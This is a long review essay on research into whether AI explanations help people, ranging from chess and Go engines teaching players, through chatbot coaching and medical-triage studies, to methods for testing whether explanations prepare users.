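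Language models often make this mistake. When Press and Golubev simply asked for motifs, Anthropic's Fable 5 produced one that checked for White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced one that checked for White's bishops on c1 and g2. Both motifs fitted the positions the models had seen but scored zero because they also held in every nearby position.

### Finding motifs first and explaining moves afterwards

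To get better motifs, Press and Golubev developed a method called BinProp. Instead of inventing a motif for each move, the language model first builds up a collection of motifs that are useful in general:

1. The researchers collect 200,000 positions. In half of them the player to move is clearly better, and in the other half clearly worse.
2. The model proposes a motif, and a program measures how often it is true in each half. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a difference of 56 percentage points.
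3. The program rejects the motif if the difference is one point or less. It also rejects a motif that mostly repeats an existing one, unless the new one separates the two halves better, in which case it replaces the old one.
4. The model sees the result and tries again, for 100 rounds.
5. To explain a particular move, the program looks for motifs in the collection that also separate the positions after that move from those after the alternative. A language model then puts the chosen motifs into words.

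The fifth step matters because a pattern can be sound in general but irrelevant to a particular move. Being ahead in material is an excellent sign, but it doesn't explain a move that wins no material. When the researchers chose motifs only by how useful they were in general, without checking them against the example positions, the average score with the model Qwen3.5 fell from 0.178 to 0.016.

BinProp raised the average score on 100 chess positions for all eight language models tested, though for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gain could have been due to chance. Fable 5 improved most, from 0.031 to 0.296. The method also raised every model's score in Go. In draughts it helped seven of the models but lowered Fable 5's score from 0.355 to 0.241.

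Even 0.296 is lower than the 0.35 or so that tossing a coin for every position would score on average. A coin would get roughly half of each group of eight right, and the score is the lowest of the three groups' results. A motif can do worse than a coin because it tends to be true in all the positions that come from one game or in none of them, and a motif that is true in all of them scores zero. BinProp's motifs are much less brittle than those the models produce when asked directly, but they still often fail to separate a good position from a similar one where the advantage has gone.

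Another result suggests that the motifs contain real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators, each using ten motifs, and checked whether they agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluators whose motifs had higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

A person may still be unable to use the motifs. Fable 5's "concrete target" motif can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king, provided that certain other conditions also hold. A computer can check all of this in a moment, but a player could hardly keep it in mind during a game. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combined several ideas like this. Most of the motifs from Opus 5, another Anthropic model, covered a single idea, and they scored almost as well, at 0.291. Opus 5's collection is probably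 better for teaching people.

Fifteen titled chess players, most of them FIDE Masters, compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. With the margin of error, that figure could range from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. On questions where everyone who answered agreed, they chose BinProp's 74.6% of the time, but this covers only 71 choices and has an even wider margin of error.

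The study did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's play. A titled player already knows about passed pawns and exposed kings, and can recognise a sensible explanation without learning anything from it. A club player might learn more, but might also be less able to tell which motifs are reliable.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

BinProp can only find patterns that a language model proposes, but a strong engine may also rely on patterns that nobody has named. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to four of the world's best players.

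When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network computes a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to some weighted combination of these numbers. They searched for concepts in four steps:

1. They compared the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines, and looked for a combination that was higher in the preferred ones. The method favoured combinations that used few of the numbers.
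2. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program that did not already know it.
3. They discarded concepts that did not contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.
4. For each remaining concept, they found positions that illustrated it well and used them as puzzles.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and main calculations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

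| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing the h-pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour draws out a pawn move that weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept and two in the four new ones.

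The grandmaster did not learn a second concept, about valuing space over material. They chose AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but missed the idea in a later one, rejecting a pawn move because Black seemed able to hold on to some extra material. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

The four players together gave 11 more correct answers than before, and the fourth player gave only one more. The study had no comparison group, so the new puzzles may simply have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The players may also have learned something less specific than the concepts, such as that the answer is usually a quiet move they would normally dismiss. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The study also didn't measure whether the grandmasters used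 the ideas in their own games.

The grandmasters saw only moves and calculations, which is roughly what any engine displays, but the positions were grouped by the idea they shared. With four examples of one idea, a player can look for what they have in common, which isn't possible with a single recommendation. The researchers had no words for the concepts, so they relied on the grandmasters to spot the common element. A beginner shown the same 12 positions would probably notice very little.

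### What Go professionals learned from AI

The best evidence that people can learn from a program and then play better without it comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Professionals could study its moves but could only guess at the reasons for them. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, displayed candidate moves for any position, with the estimated chance of winning after each and the predicted continuation.

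Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence of events to ask whether seeing an AI's moves is enough. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated how much lower Leela Zero estimated the chance of winning to be than if the player had made the program's choice. If the estimates were 56% and 60%, the gap was four percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points.

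The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it shrank markedly after the release of Leela Zero. Almost all of the improvement was in each player's first 50 moves. Players doing military service, who had little access to the programs, showed no clear improvement. Shin and colleagues concluded that professionals learned from AI once they could observe its reasoning, not just its actions.

The timing fits this conclusion, but Leela Zero's release also let players practise against a superhuman opponent whenever they liked and check any move from their own games. Only 19 months separated the two events, and ideas from AlphaGo's games may have taken longer than that to spread. The comparison with players in the military has a similar weakness. Besides lacking a computer program, they could play at most one tournament a month and were cut off from new trends in the game.

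"Reasoning" is also a generous word for what Leela Zero displayed, which was scores, moves and continuations without any statement of why one move was better. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) offer the simpler account that players can improve by repeatedly comparing their own choices with the program's, even though AI doesn't yet explain why a choice is better. This fits the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people learned well by answering alone and then finding out whether they were right, although those participants were also told why.

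Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. Before Go programs became publicly available, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players made fewer serious errors and more often chose the program's best move. Younger players improved more than older ones.

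### Did they only memorise openings?

A player who had memorised the program's opening moves would also match it more often and make fewer early errors. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested this explanation on more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, using the program KataGo to judge them. The quality of play had changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. If players had only memorised the best moves, three things should have been true:

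- **Only moves that matched the program's should have improved.** About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
- **Only the earliest moves should have improved.** By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves never seen before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.
- **Players should have done no better once an opponent left the memorised line.** Their replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices improved as well.

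These results rule out the idea that players merely recited whole sequences of moves. They are weaker evidence against the idea that players memorised shorter sequences or single moves. Much of a Go opening is played in the four corners, and a player can use a memorised corner sequence even when the board as a whole is new. A move that wasn't KataGo's first choice may have been its second, or the first choice of another program, so players could still have memorised it. If players had learned principles that apply throughout the game, we might also expect their later moves to improve, but Shin, Kim and Kim found little improvement after each player's first 50 moves. However, the principles may be harder to apply later on, when the fighting is more complicated and games have less in common.

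Professionals also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. The moves that made these departures improved by about 1.1 percentage points after the arrival of superhuman AI, compared with 0.6 for other moves. To check whether players had copied the new moves from private sessions with a program, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record of known play. The increase in novelty hardly changed. They suggest that AI encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their decisions, but note that their data can't establish either step.

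*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When this dependence is strong, one move can affect several parts at once. By this measure, professional play was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to change after 2008, and changed most between 2016 and 2019, moving closer to the way strong programs play. Some of the change in style therefore began before AlphaGo, when much weaker programs were improving, so not everything new in professional Go after 2016 came from AlphaGo or its successors. This doesn't contradict the finding that the quality of moves rose mainly after 2016, since players can change their style without playing better.

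Together, the Go studies make it likely that professionals learned something more general than a list of moves, at least about the first part of the game, but they don't show how. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* compares dates and access, and none of the researchers recorded what players did with the programs. Unlike AlphaGo's published games, Leela Zero let players change the position and check the scores again. A chess player can do the same with the fork, moving one piece at a time to see when White's advantage disappears. The player can work out the pattern this way without an explanation from the engine, but has to know which pieces are worth moving.

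## Asking the system follow-up questions

Go players could change a position in Leela Zero and see the new score, but they couldn't ask why one move was better than another. People can ask a conversational system almost anything. If they can ask when a difficulty arises, does the system still need to explain reasons, limits and next steps in advance?

Most explanation given in advance is never used. The player will use only ten of the 29,524 instructions in the ten-move chess policy described earlier. An adviser who answers questions during the game has to give only those ten, and can fit each one to what has just happened.

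Gilbert (1989) says in *Explanation and dialogue* that a system with only one chance to explain has to guess what the user already knows, with little evidence from how they use the computer. He suggests that the system assume the user knows everything necessary and let them ask if they don't, so that their question shows what was missing.

### When an explanation can wait

We can roughly calculate when this works. Let r be the time it takes to read a warning, p the chance that the difficulty arises, and q the chance that a user who runs into it notices and gets an answer in time. Asking takes time a, and failing to ask does harm H, also measured in lost time.

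1. Giving the warning in advance costs every user r.
2. Leaving it out costs p × (qa + (1 − q)H) on average.
3. The explanation can wait if the second cost is smaller.

Suppose the warning takes 10 seconds to read, the difficulty affects 1% of users, and asking takes a minute.

| Difficulty | Chance of asking in time | Harm otherwise | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy to put right | 95% | 1 hour | 2.4 seconds |
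| Hard to notice | 50% | 1 hour | 18 seconds |
| Obvious but dangerous | 95% | 100 hours | 181 seconds |

Only the first explanation should be delayed. The calculation overstates the benefit of advance warnings because it assumes that people read and remember them, but the photocopier users apparently missed a one-line instruction.

### What asking later requires

To ask follow-up questions, a user needs time and access to the adviser. A doctor whose patient's blood pressure is collapsing may not have a minute to type a question and read the reply. *Owl*, a paper about a university computing service, describes users who needed help when the consulting office was closed or the manual was missing, and presents a program that offered help 24 hours a day. Chatbots have largely solved this access problem, but a chess player in a tournament still can't consult one.

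People may not notice when they need an explanation. Gilbert observes that they usually want one only when something surprises them. A wrong recommendation that looks normal causes no surprise, so they are unlikely to ask about it. He also notes that people explain things to each other throughout their conversations but seldom asked computers for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. He suggests that they didn't expect a useful answer. That reason is weaker now than it was in 1989, but a wrong recommendation that looks normal still doesn't surprise people.

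The user must then describe the difficulty. *An overview of on-line assistance* (Wasson and Akselsen, 1992) points out that users can't ask for a feature they don't know exists. It cites research in which people used only about 40% of what their software could do, and another study in which an on-screen manual helped experienced users but made inexperienced ones perform worse. Human advisers sometimes get round this by inferring the user's goal and responding to that instead of the literal question.

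Finally, the system needs information about what has changed. In the chess example, the user pushed the g-pawn and Black's king moved to d7. If the user asks a chatbot whether knight to c7 still works, and mentions the pawn move but not the king move, the chatbot may well say yes, even though the king could take the knight.

### Advisers who took over the problem

Woods relied on studies of computer advisers by Alty and Coombs (1980), published as *Face-to-Face Guidance of University Computer Users*. According to Thomas's *Conversation Analysis in Interactive Computer System Design* (1990), they recorded conversations between users and advisers and asked the participants how they saw what had happened. Most conversations had three stages: the user stated a query, the adviser asked for more information and worked out a solution, and the adviser gave it to the user.

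In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser controlled all of this and said little about how they had reached the answer. The answer usually worked, but it often solved too narrow a problem. If a researcher asks how to print more decimal places, for example, an adviser can answer in one sentence without discovering that the results are wrong because the program rounds them too early.

In the more successful encounters, the user and the adviser shared control. The user knew the task, the adviser knew the computer system, and each stepped outside their own field. But Woods describes these users as already experienced with computers. The conversations may have gone well because the users knew enough to describe their difficulties and question the answers, so sharing control may not work as well with a novice.

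Thomas criticises Alty and Coombs for treating conversation as passing finished messages from one mind to another, when people work out together what they mean. The criticism applies more to Alty and Coombs's three stages than to their contrast between good and bad encounters, because if the user and adviser have to work out the query together, the user can't finish stating it before the adviser begins.

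In other research that Wasson and Akselsen review, people consulting an expert had often already thought of a remedy and wanted the expert to evaluate it. They cared more about how to fix the problem than how the expert had identified its cause. A good follow-up question may therefore propose a remedy, such as "Could I restart it instead?"

### What people said to a chatbot, and how they played without it

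Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied whether the way people question a chatbot is related to how well they later perform a task without it. They recruited online workers who could write a competent prompt and did not consider themselves skilled at the game in the study.

In the first study, 139 people solved a Connect Four puzzle with a chatbot and then a similar puzzle alone. In the second, 111 people finished a game of Othello with the chatbot and then two more alone, while another 100 played all three without it. Othello players try to cover most of a 64-square board with discs of their colour and capture their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line.

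The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-5.5, to act as a coach but to give answers on request. They supplied it with the best move each time so that its help would vary more in form than in accuracy. They then classified everything people typed. The two most notable kinds of message were thinking aloud, such as "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three", and asking for a solution, such as "What should I do now?" The table shows how the share of each kind correlated with Othello scores.

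| Kind of message | Score with the chatbot | Score alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who often asked for moves did better while they had help but worse later. Those who thought aloud did better only when they no longer had help. In Connect Four, thinking aloud was also linked to later success. Asking for a move wasn't always a bad sign in that game, and the more successful players were more likely to include some of their own reasoning when they asked.

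Two conversations show how much the messages differed. One Othello player began with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player won narrowly with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another player proposed a square because it would capture the most discs, and argued that White couldn't take the corner next. The chatbot showed that White could, along a diagonal, and the player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. Asking only for the best move would never have exposed that mistake. This player averaged 36 discs alone, the joint highest score.

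The way users worded their messages also influenced the kind of help they got. Li and colleagues rewrote real messages while keeping the position and the rest of the conversation the same. The chatbot more often just named a move when they turned a message into a direct request for one, and more often described the state of the board when they turned it into a question about the previous move. The experiment does not show whether wording changes what people learn.

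### Did doing well with the chatbot make people worse?

Among the 97 people who finished all three Othello games, scores with the chatbot had a correlation of −0.307 with scores when playing alone. By the researchers' cut-offs, 29 people succeeded with the chatbot, and 11 of them also succeeded alone. Of the other 68, 45 succeeded alone.

Compared with people who never had a chatbot, those who had its help showed no sign of harm on average. In the first game, people with the chatbot averaged 27.3 discs, and those without it averaged 21.5. In the later games, the people who had used the chatbot averaged 0.25 discs more than those who hadn't, with a margin of error from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

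The correlation can be negative without harm because the chatbot knew the best move, so a high score in the first game partly measured how often people took its advice. In this invented example, half the people prefer to work things out and half prefer to ask for moves:

| | First game, with chatbot | Later games | Later games if they had never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to work things out | 24 | 30 | 30 |
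| Prefer to ask for moves | 31 | 27 | 27 |

The people who had the higher scores in the first game had the lower scores later, but the chatbot did not affect anyone's later play.

The averages don't rule out harm to some people either, because gains for others could have cancelled it out. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages scored 1.78 discs more in the later games than people who had no chatbot. But they chose to think aloud, and may have been people who study a board carefully anyway. The researchers checked each person's first move, made before the chatbot was available, and their self-rated skill. Neither accounted for the link, but both predicted later scores poorly. A stronger test would ask randomly chosen people to explain their thinking, and would leave a longer gap between using the chatbot and playing alone, which was only minutes in this study.

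### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The Othello chatbot had access to the board, so players didn't have to describe it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which facts to mention. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics.

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

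| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better on either measure than people using their normal methods. Model users could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, so a lack of time or access does not explain the result.

Information was lost in both directions between the person and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out part of the description. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but people's final answers included one only about half as often. People often had several suggestions to choose from and no good way to tell which was right. About as much information was lost after the model mentioned the condition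 as before, so better diagnoses would have solved only part of the problem.

The participants were reading about symptoms they did not have. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted where people would fail.

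### Newer models, mostly tested without people

Those three models are now old. Many newer tests leave out the user, so they can't show whether better models have solved the problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes one such test, which used 60 written cases based on 30 clinical scenarios. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way, because it is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context.

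*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The 51.6% figure combined 16 variants of each case, and on the basic versions ChatGPT Health underestimated only one emergency in four. Six other leading models gave an acceptable answer to 81.8% of the basic cases. When the researchers reworded cases to sound more like a patient, errors shifted towards advice that was not urgent enough if the description was sparse, as it often was from Bean and colleagues' participants.

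OpenAI's defence depends on the model asking for missing information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models at 135 points in medical cases, where they had to choose among four actions, including seeking clarification. Seeking clarification was the right choice at 37 points. GPT-5.6-Sol chose it at 10 of those, three other models at three or four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at none. The result gives little reason to assume that a model would ask more readily in an ordinary conversation than when choosing from a list, though it might.

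### What a system can do without being asked

The most direct remedy is for the system to ask about the user's circumstances. Symptom-checking apps do this through a series of questions. In one randomised trial, a good app raised people's accuracy in choosing the right level of care from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model made no difference. The questions may explain the app's advantage, although the app and the language model also differed in other ways.

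*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* describes a chatbot whose designers first consulted 20 patients and carers and 16 community health workers in Beijing. These participants had trouble starting and steering conversations with a chatbot and correcting its mistakes, so the designers built theirs to draw out the patient's symptoms instead of waiting for a well-written description. All eight people in a pilot said they understood their simulated consultations better, though that doesn't show that they made better decisions.

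The controlling advisers Alty and Coombs observed did ask questions, but to get facts for solving the problem as they saw it. Asking more questions therefore won't by itself produce the better kind of encounter that Alty and Coombs also observed. A system should also ask what the user is trying to achieve and what they have already tried or plan to do. "How long have you had the headache?" helps with the diagnosis, while "What made you ask about it today?" may reveal that it started suddenly an hour ago and is the worst the person has ever had.

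A system can also tell users which signs mean they should come back. Doctors call this safety-netting. For example, a doctor might say, "This is probably a stomach bug, but go to hospital if the pain moves to the lower right of your belly." That gives the patient something definite to notice and report, whereas "Come back if it gets worse" leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse. The warning has to come with the original advice, because a patient who doesn't know that the change matters has no reason to ask about it.

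**Checking understanding.** A system can ask users what they will do next and what would change their mind. Their answers reveal more than a reply to "Do you understand?", since people can say yes to that whether or not they understand. These questions might have helped the participants in Bean and colleagues' study who saw a relevant condition in the conversation but left it out of their answer. The Othello player's mistake about diagonals came to light in a similar way, when the player explained their reasoning, though without being prompted. Li and colleagues suggest prompting people to explain their thinking, but only as an idea to test.

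Some early help systems monitored what users did and offered advice without waiting for a question. Wasson and Akselsen describe WIZARD, a program from 1983 that detected when someone copied a file under a new name and deleted the original, and told them about the command for renaming files. Someone who didn't know the command existed couldn't have asked for it. But WIZARD recognised only clumsy methods that had worked, because it inferred what users wanted from what they had managed to do, so it couldn't help those whose attempts had failed.

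## Testing whether an explanation prepared the user

Asking people what they will do next and what would change their minds tests both them and the explanation. If people who read the explanation answer no better than people who didn't, it has not prepared them. Researchers often use an easier test, or none. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 62 articles about explanations from AI systems. In that review, 97% of the articles stressed that explanations serve a need of users, but 41% did not test theirs on users.

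The table lists six common measures. The later ones come closer to showing that a person can act well when things change, but each can mislead.

| Measure | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People like the explanation | They may like one that makes errors harder to spot |
| Felt understanding | People believe they understand | Confidence can rise without ability |
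| Predicting the system's outputs | People know how the system behaves | The system may behave badly |
| Decisions with help | Person and system do well together | Accepting everything from an accurate system also scores well |
| Decisions after the system is removed | People can do the task alone | They may have learned from practice, or remember old answers |
| Decisions in a changed situation | People can tell when advice no longer applies | If every test case has changed, rejecting all advice scores well |

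### Ratings and lists of actions

Ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the chess experiment with placebic explanations, players were about as satisfied with empty sentences as with informative ones. It may also be unclear what people are rating. The doctors and teachers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed used "the system" to mean the algorithm, its explanations and even the "contact us" button. If such a user rates "the system" as unhelpful, the developer can't tell which part needs work.

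Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers use their catalogue to state in advance which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take it. Their example is a program that helps welfare workers find children at risk of violence. The developers might show a risk score and expect it to change which cases workers investigate. If workers instead want to discuss the case with a colleague, the developers could add earlier decisions by other staff and the reasons for them.

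This is more informative than asking whether an explanation was helpful, but developers using the catalogue still need a test. Half of its 60 actions are mental, such as understanding the model or recognising options. Across the 14 interviews, the researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, compared with 270 in the outside world and 200 on the screen. One doctor, for example, planned to trust the application more. A developer who ticks off "understands the model" because users say they do has measured only whether users feel they understand it.

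### Predicting the answer to an altered question

A stricter test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether people can use the explanation to predict how the system would answer a slightly different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation led the reader to the right prediction, even though not all birds can fly.

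Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write up to ten related questions that the explanation should help with.
3. People work out which answer the explanation implies for each question, and set aside any for which it implies none.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with what people expected.

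An explanation's precision is the share of its implied answers that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75%. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between those questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

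In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that BLTs contain pork, which people in Morocco don't commonly eat. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. The first explanation could help a traveller looking for food, but it misled anyone using it to predict GPT-4's answer about pork belly.

On yes-or-no questions like this one, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77% either way. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

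These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader might have guessed many of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

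If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has produced 6 of the 20 points of improvement that were possible, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differed in one or two details. The models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

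Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### People gained less than language models did

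Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both language models and people. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the questions a second time, since no group did that without an explanation.

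The language models gained far more from explanations, 15 to 31 percentage points on average. The comparison isn't exact, because the models could decline to make a prediction, but it suggests that an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

One volunteer first predicted correctly, then switched to the wrong answer after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer took the comparison to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. The result also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. People gained six points when the new question included extra background facts, and lost two when GPT-3.5 had written it.

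A single mismatch between an explanation and a model's next answer is weak evidence because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, language models can respond differently each time. To deal with this, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in only one of 30. A programmer who learns that the names misled the model can predict when this will happen again and avoid it.

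Karvonen and colleagues then asked a language model to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the second model's internal activity did not improve these predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but one, which describes the activity in words, connected the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. A user who gets a list of influential features has the same difficulty.

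### Predicting the system is not solving the problem

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Knowing this rule would let someone predict every refusal, which would help them monitor the model. But it wouldn't help them decide which requests are dangerous, because the model would refuse a historian's question about the atomic bomb and answer a question about how to make nerve gas.

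If a system is right 75% of the time, someone who can predict its every answer and copies those answers will also be right 75% of the time. To do better, they also need to know something about the problem.

The difference matters for interpreting a recent experiment on transfer, which means applying what was learned in one case to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, taught people how a program weighed the factors in one kind of estimate, then tested them on a related kind. For example, someone might learn how the program estimated a patient's risk of diabetes and then have to work out its estimates for heart disease. Some participants saw how each weight changed between the two. Age, for instance, counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease, while body mass index counted about the same.

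Among 400 people, across two subjects, health and air pollution, those who saw the changes predicted the second set of estimates best. In the health version, they also recalled more accurately how the weights had changed. The groups did not differ significantly in how clear they found the relationship, so their sense of understanding did not reflect the difference in performance.

But the test was whether people could reproduce the output of a simplified version of the program in a single session, which typically lasted 71 minutes. They did not have to judge a patient's actual risk. In the simplified version, higher blood sugar raised the predicted risk of one disease and lowered that of the other. Doctors regard high blood sugar as a risk factor for both, so a participant who learned the simplified version perfectly might understand the program better but be misled about heart disease.

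### When a substitute task gives a different answer

Researchers call predicting the system's output a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to help with. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a proxy task and a real decision would lead to the same conclusions. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content was above a certain level.

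The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals it had treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised, which could reveal errors such as mistaking beetroot for bacon. In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves, with help from the AI's recommendation.

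People who were predicting the AI's output preferred the similar meals and trusted them more. People who were making the decision preferred and trusted the ingredients more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals. A developer who went by users' preferences in the real task would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors. People in the proxy task preferred the better explanation, but probably by luck, since they weren't trying to catch errors.

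Buçinca and colleagues argue that a proxy task makes people pay attention to the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. An explanation may look useful only because the test gave people a reason to read it. Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that thinking aloud made people put more effort into the decision, so studies in which people talk through their choices may overstate how carefully they would normally read explanations.

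Van der Waa and colleagues found another case where understanding the system did not lead to better decisions. They asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and needed to choose a dose of insulin with a program's advice. They compared two kinds of explanation:

- **Rule-based:** The temperature is below 10 degrees, so the program advises a lower dose. Above 30 degrees, it would have advised a normal one.
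- **Example-based:** Yesterday it was 7 degrees, and a lower dose proved correct. Two months ago it was 31 degrees, and a normal dose proved correct.

The researchers expected rules to improve people's understanding of the program and examples to be more persuasive. Rules did improve understanding slightly, but both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. Neither led to better decisions than giving no explanation.

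Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this was because both kinds gave details about a single decision but not the reasons behind it. The rule in the example doesn't cover a day when it is 20 degrees. It also doesn't help a patient who spends a freezing day in a heated office, because it leaves out the reason temperature matters. The bare rule about tetracycline also lacked a reason.

### What an explanation could be worth

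When an explanation fails to improve decisions, either it contained nothing useful or people didn't make good use of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to tell these apart. The most an explanation could be worth on its own is the best average payoff anyone could achieve with it, minus the best they could achieve without it. In symbols,

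value = Σ P(z) × max E[u(a, s) | z] − max E[u(a, s)]

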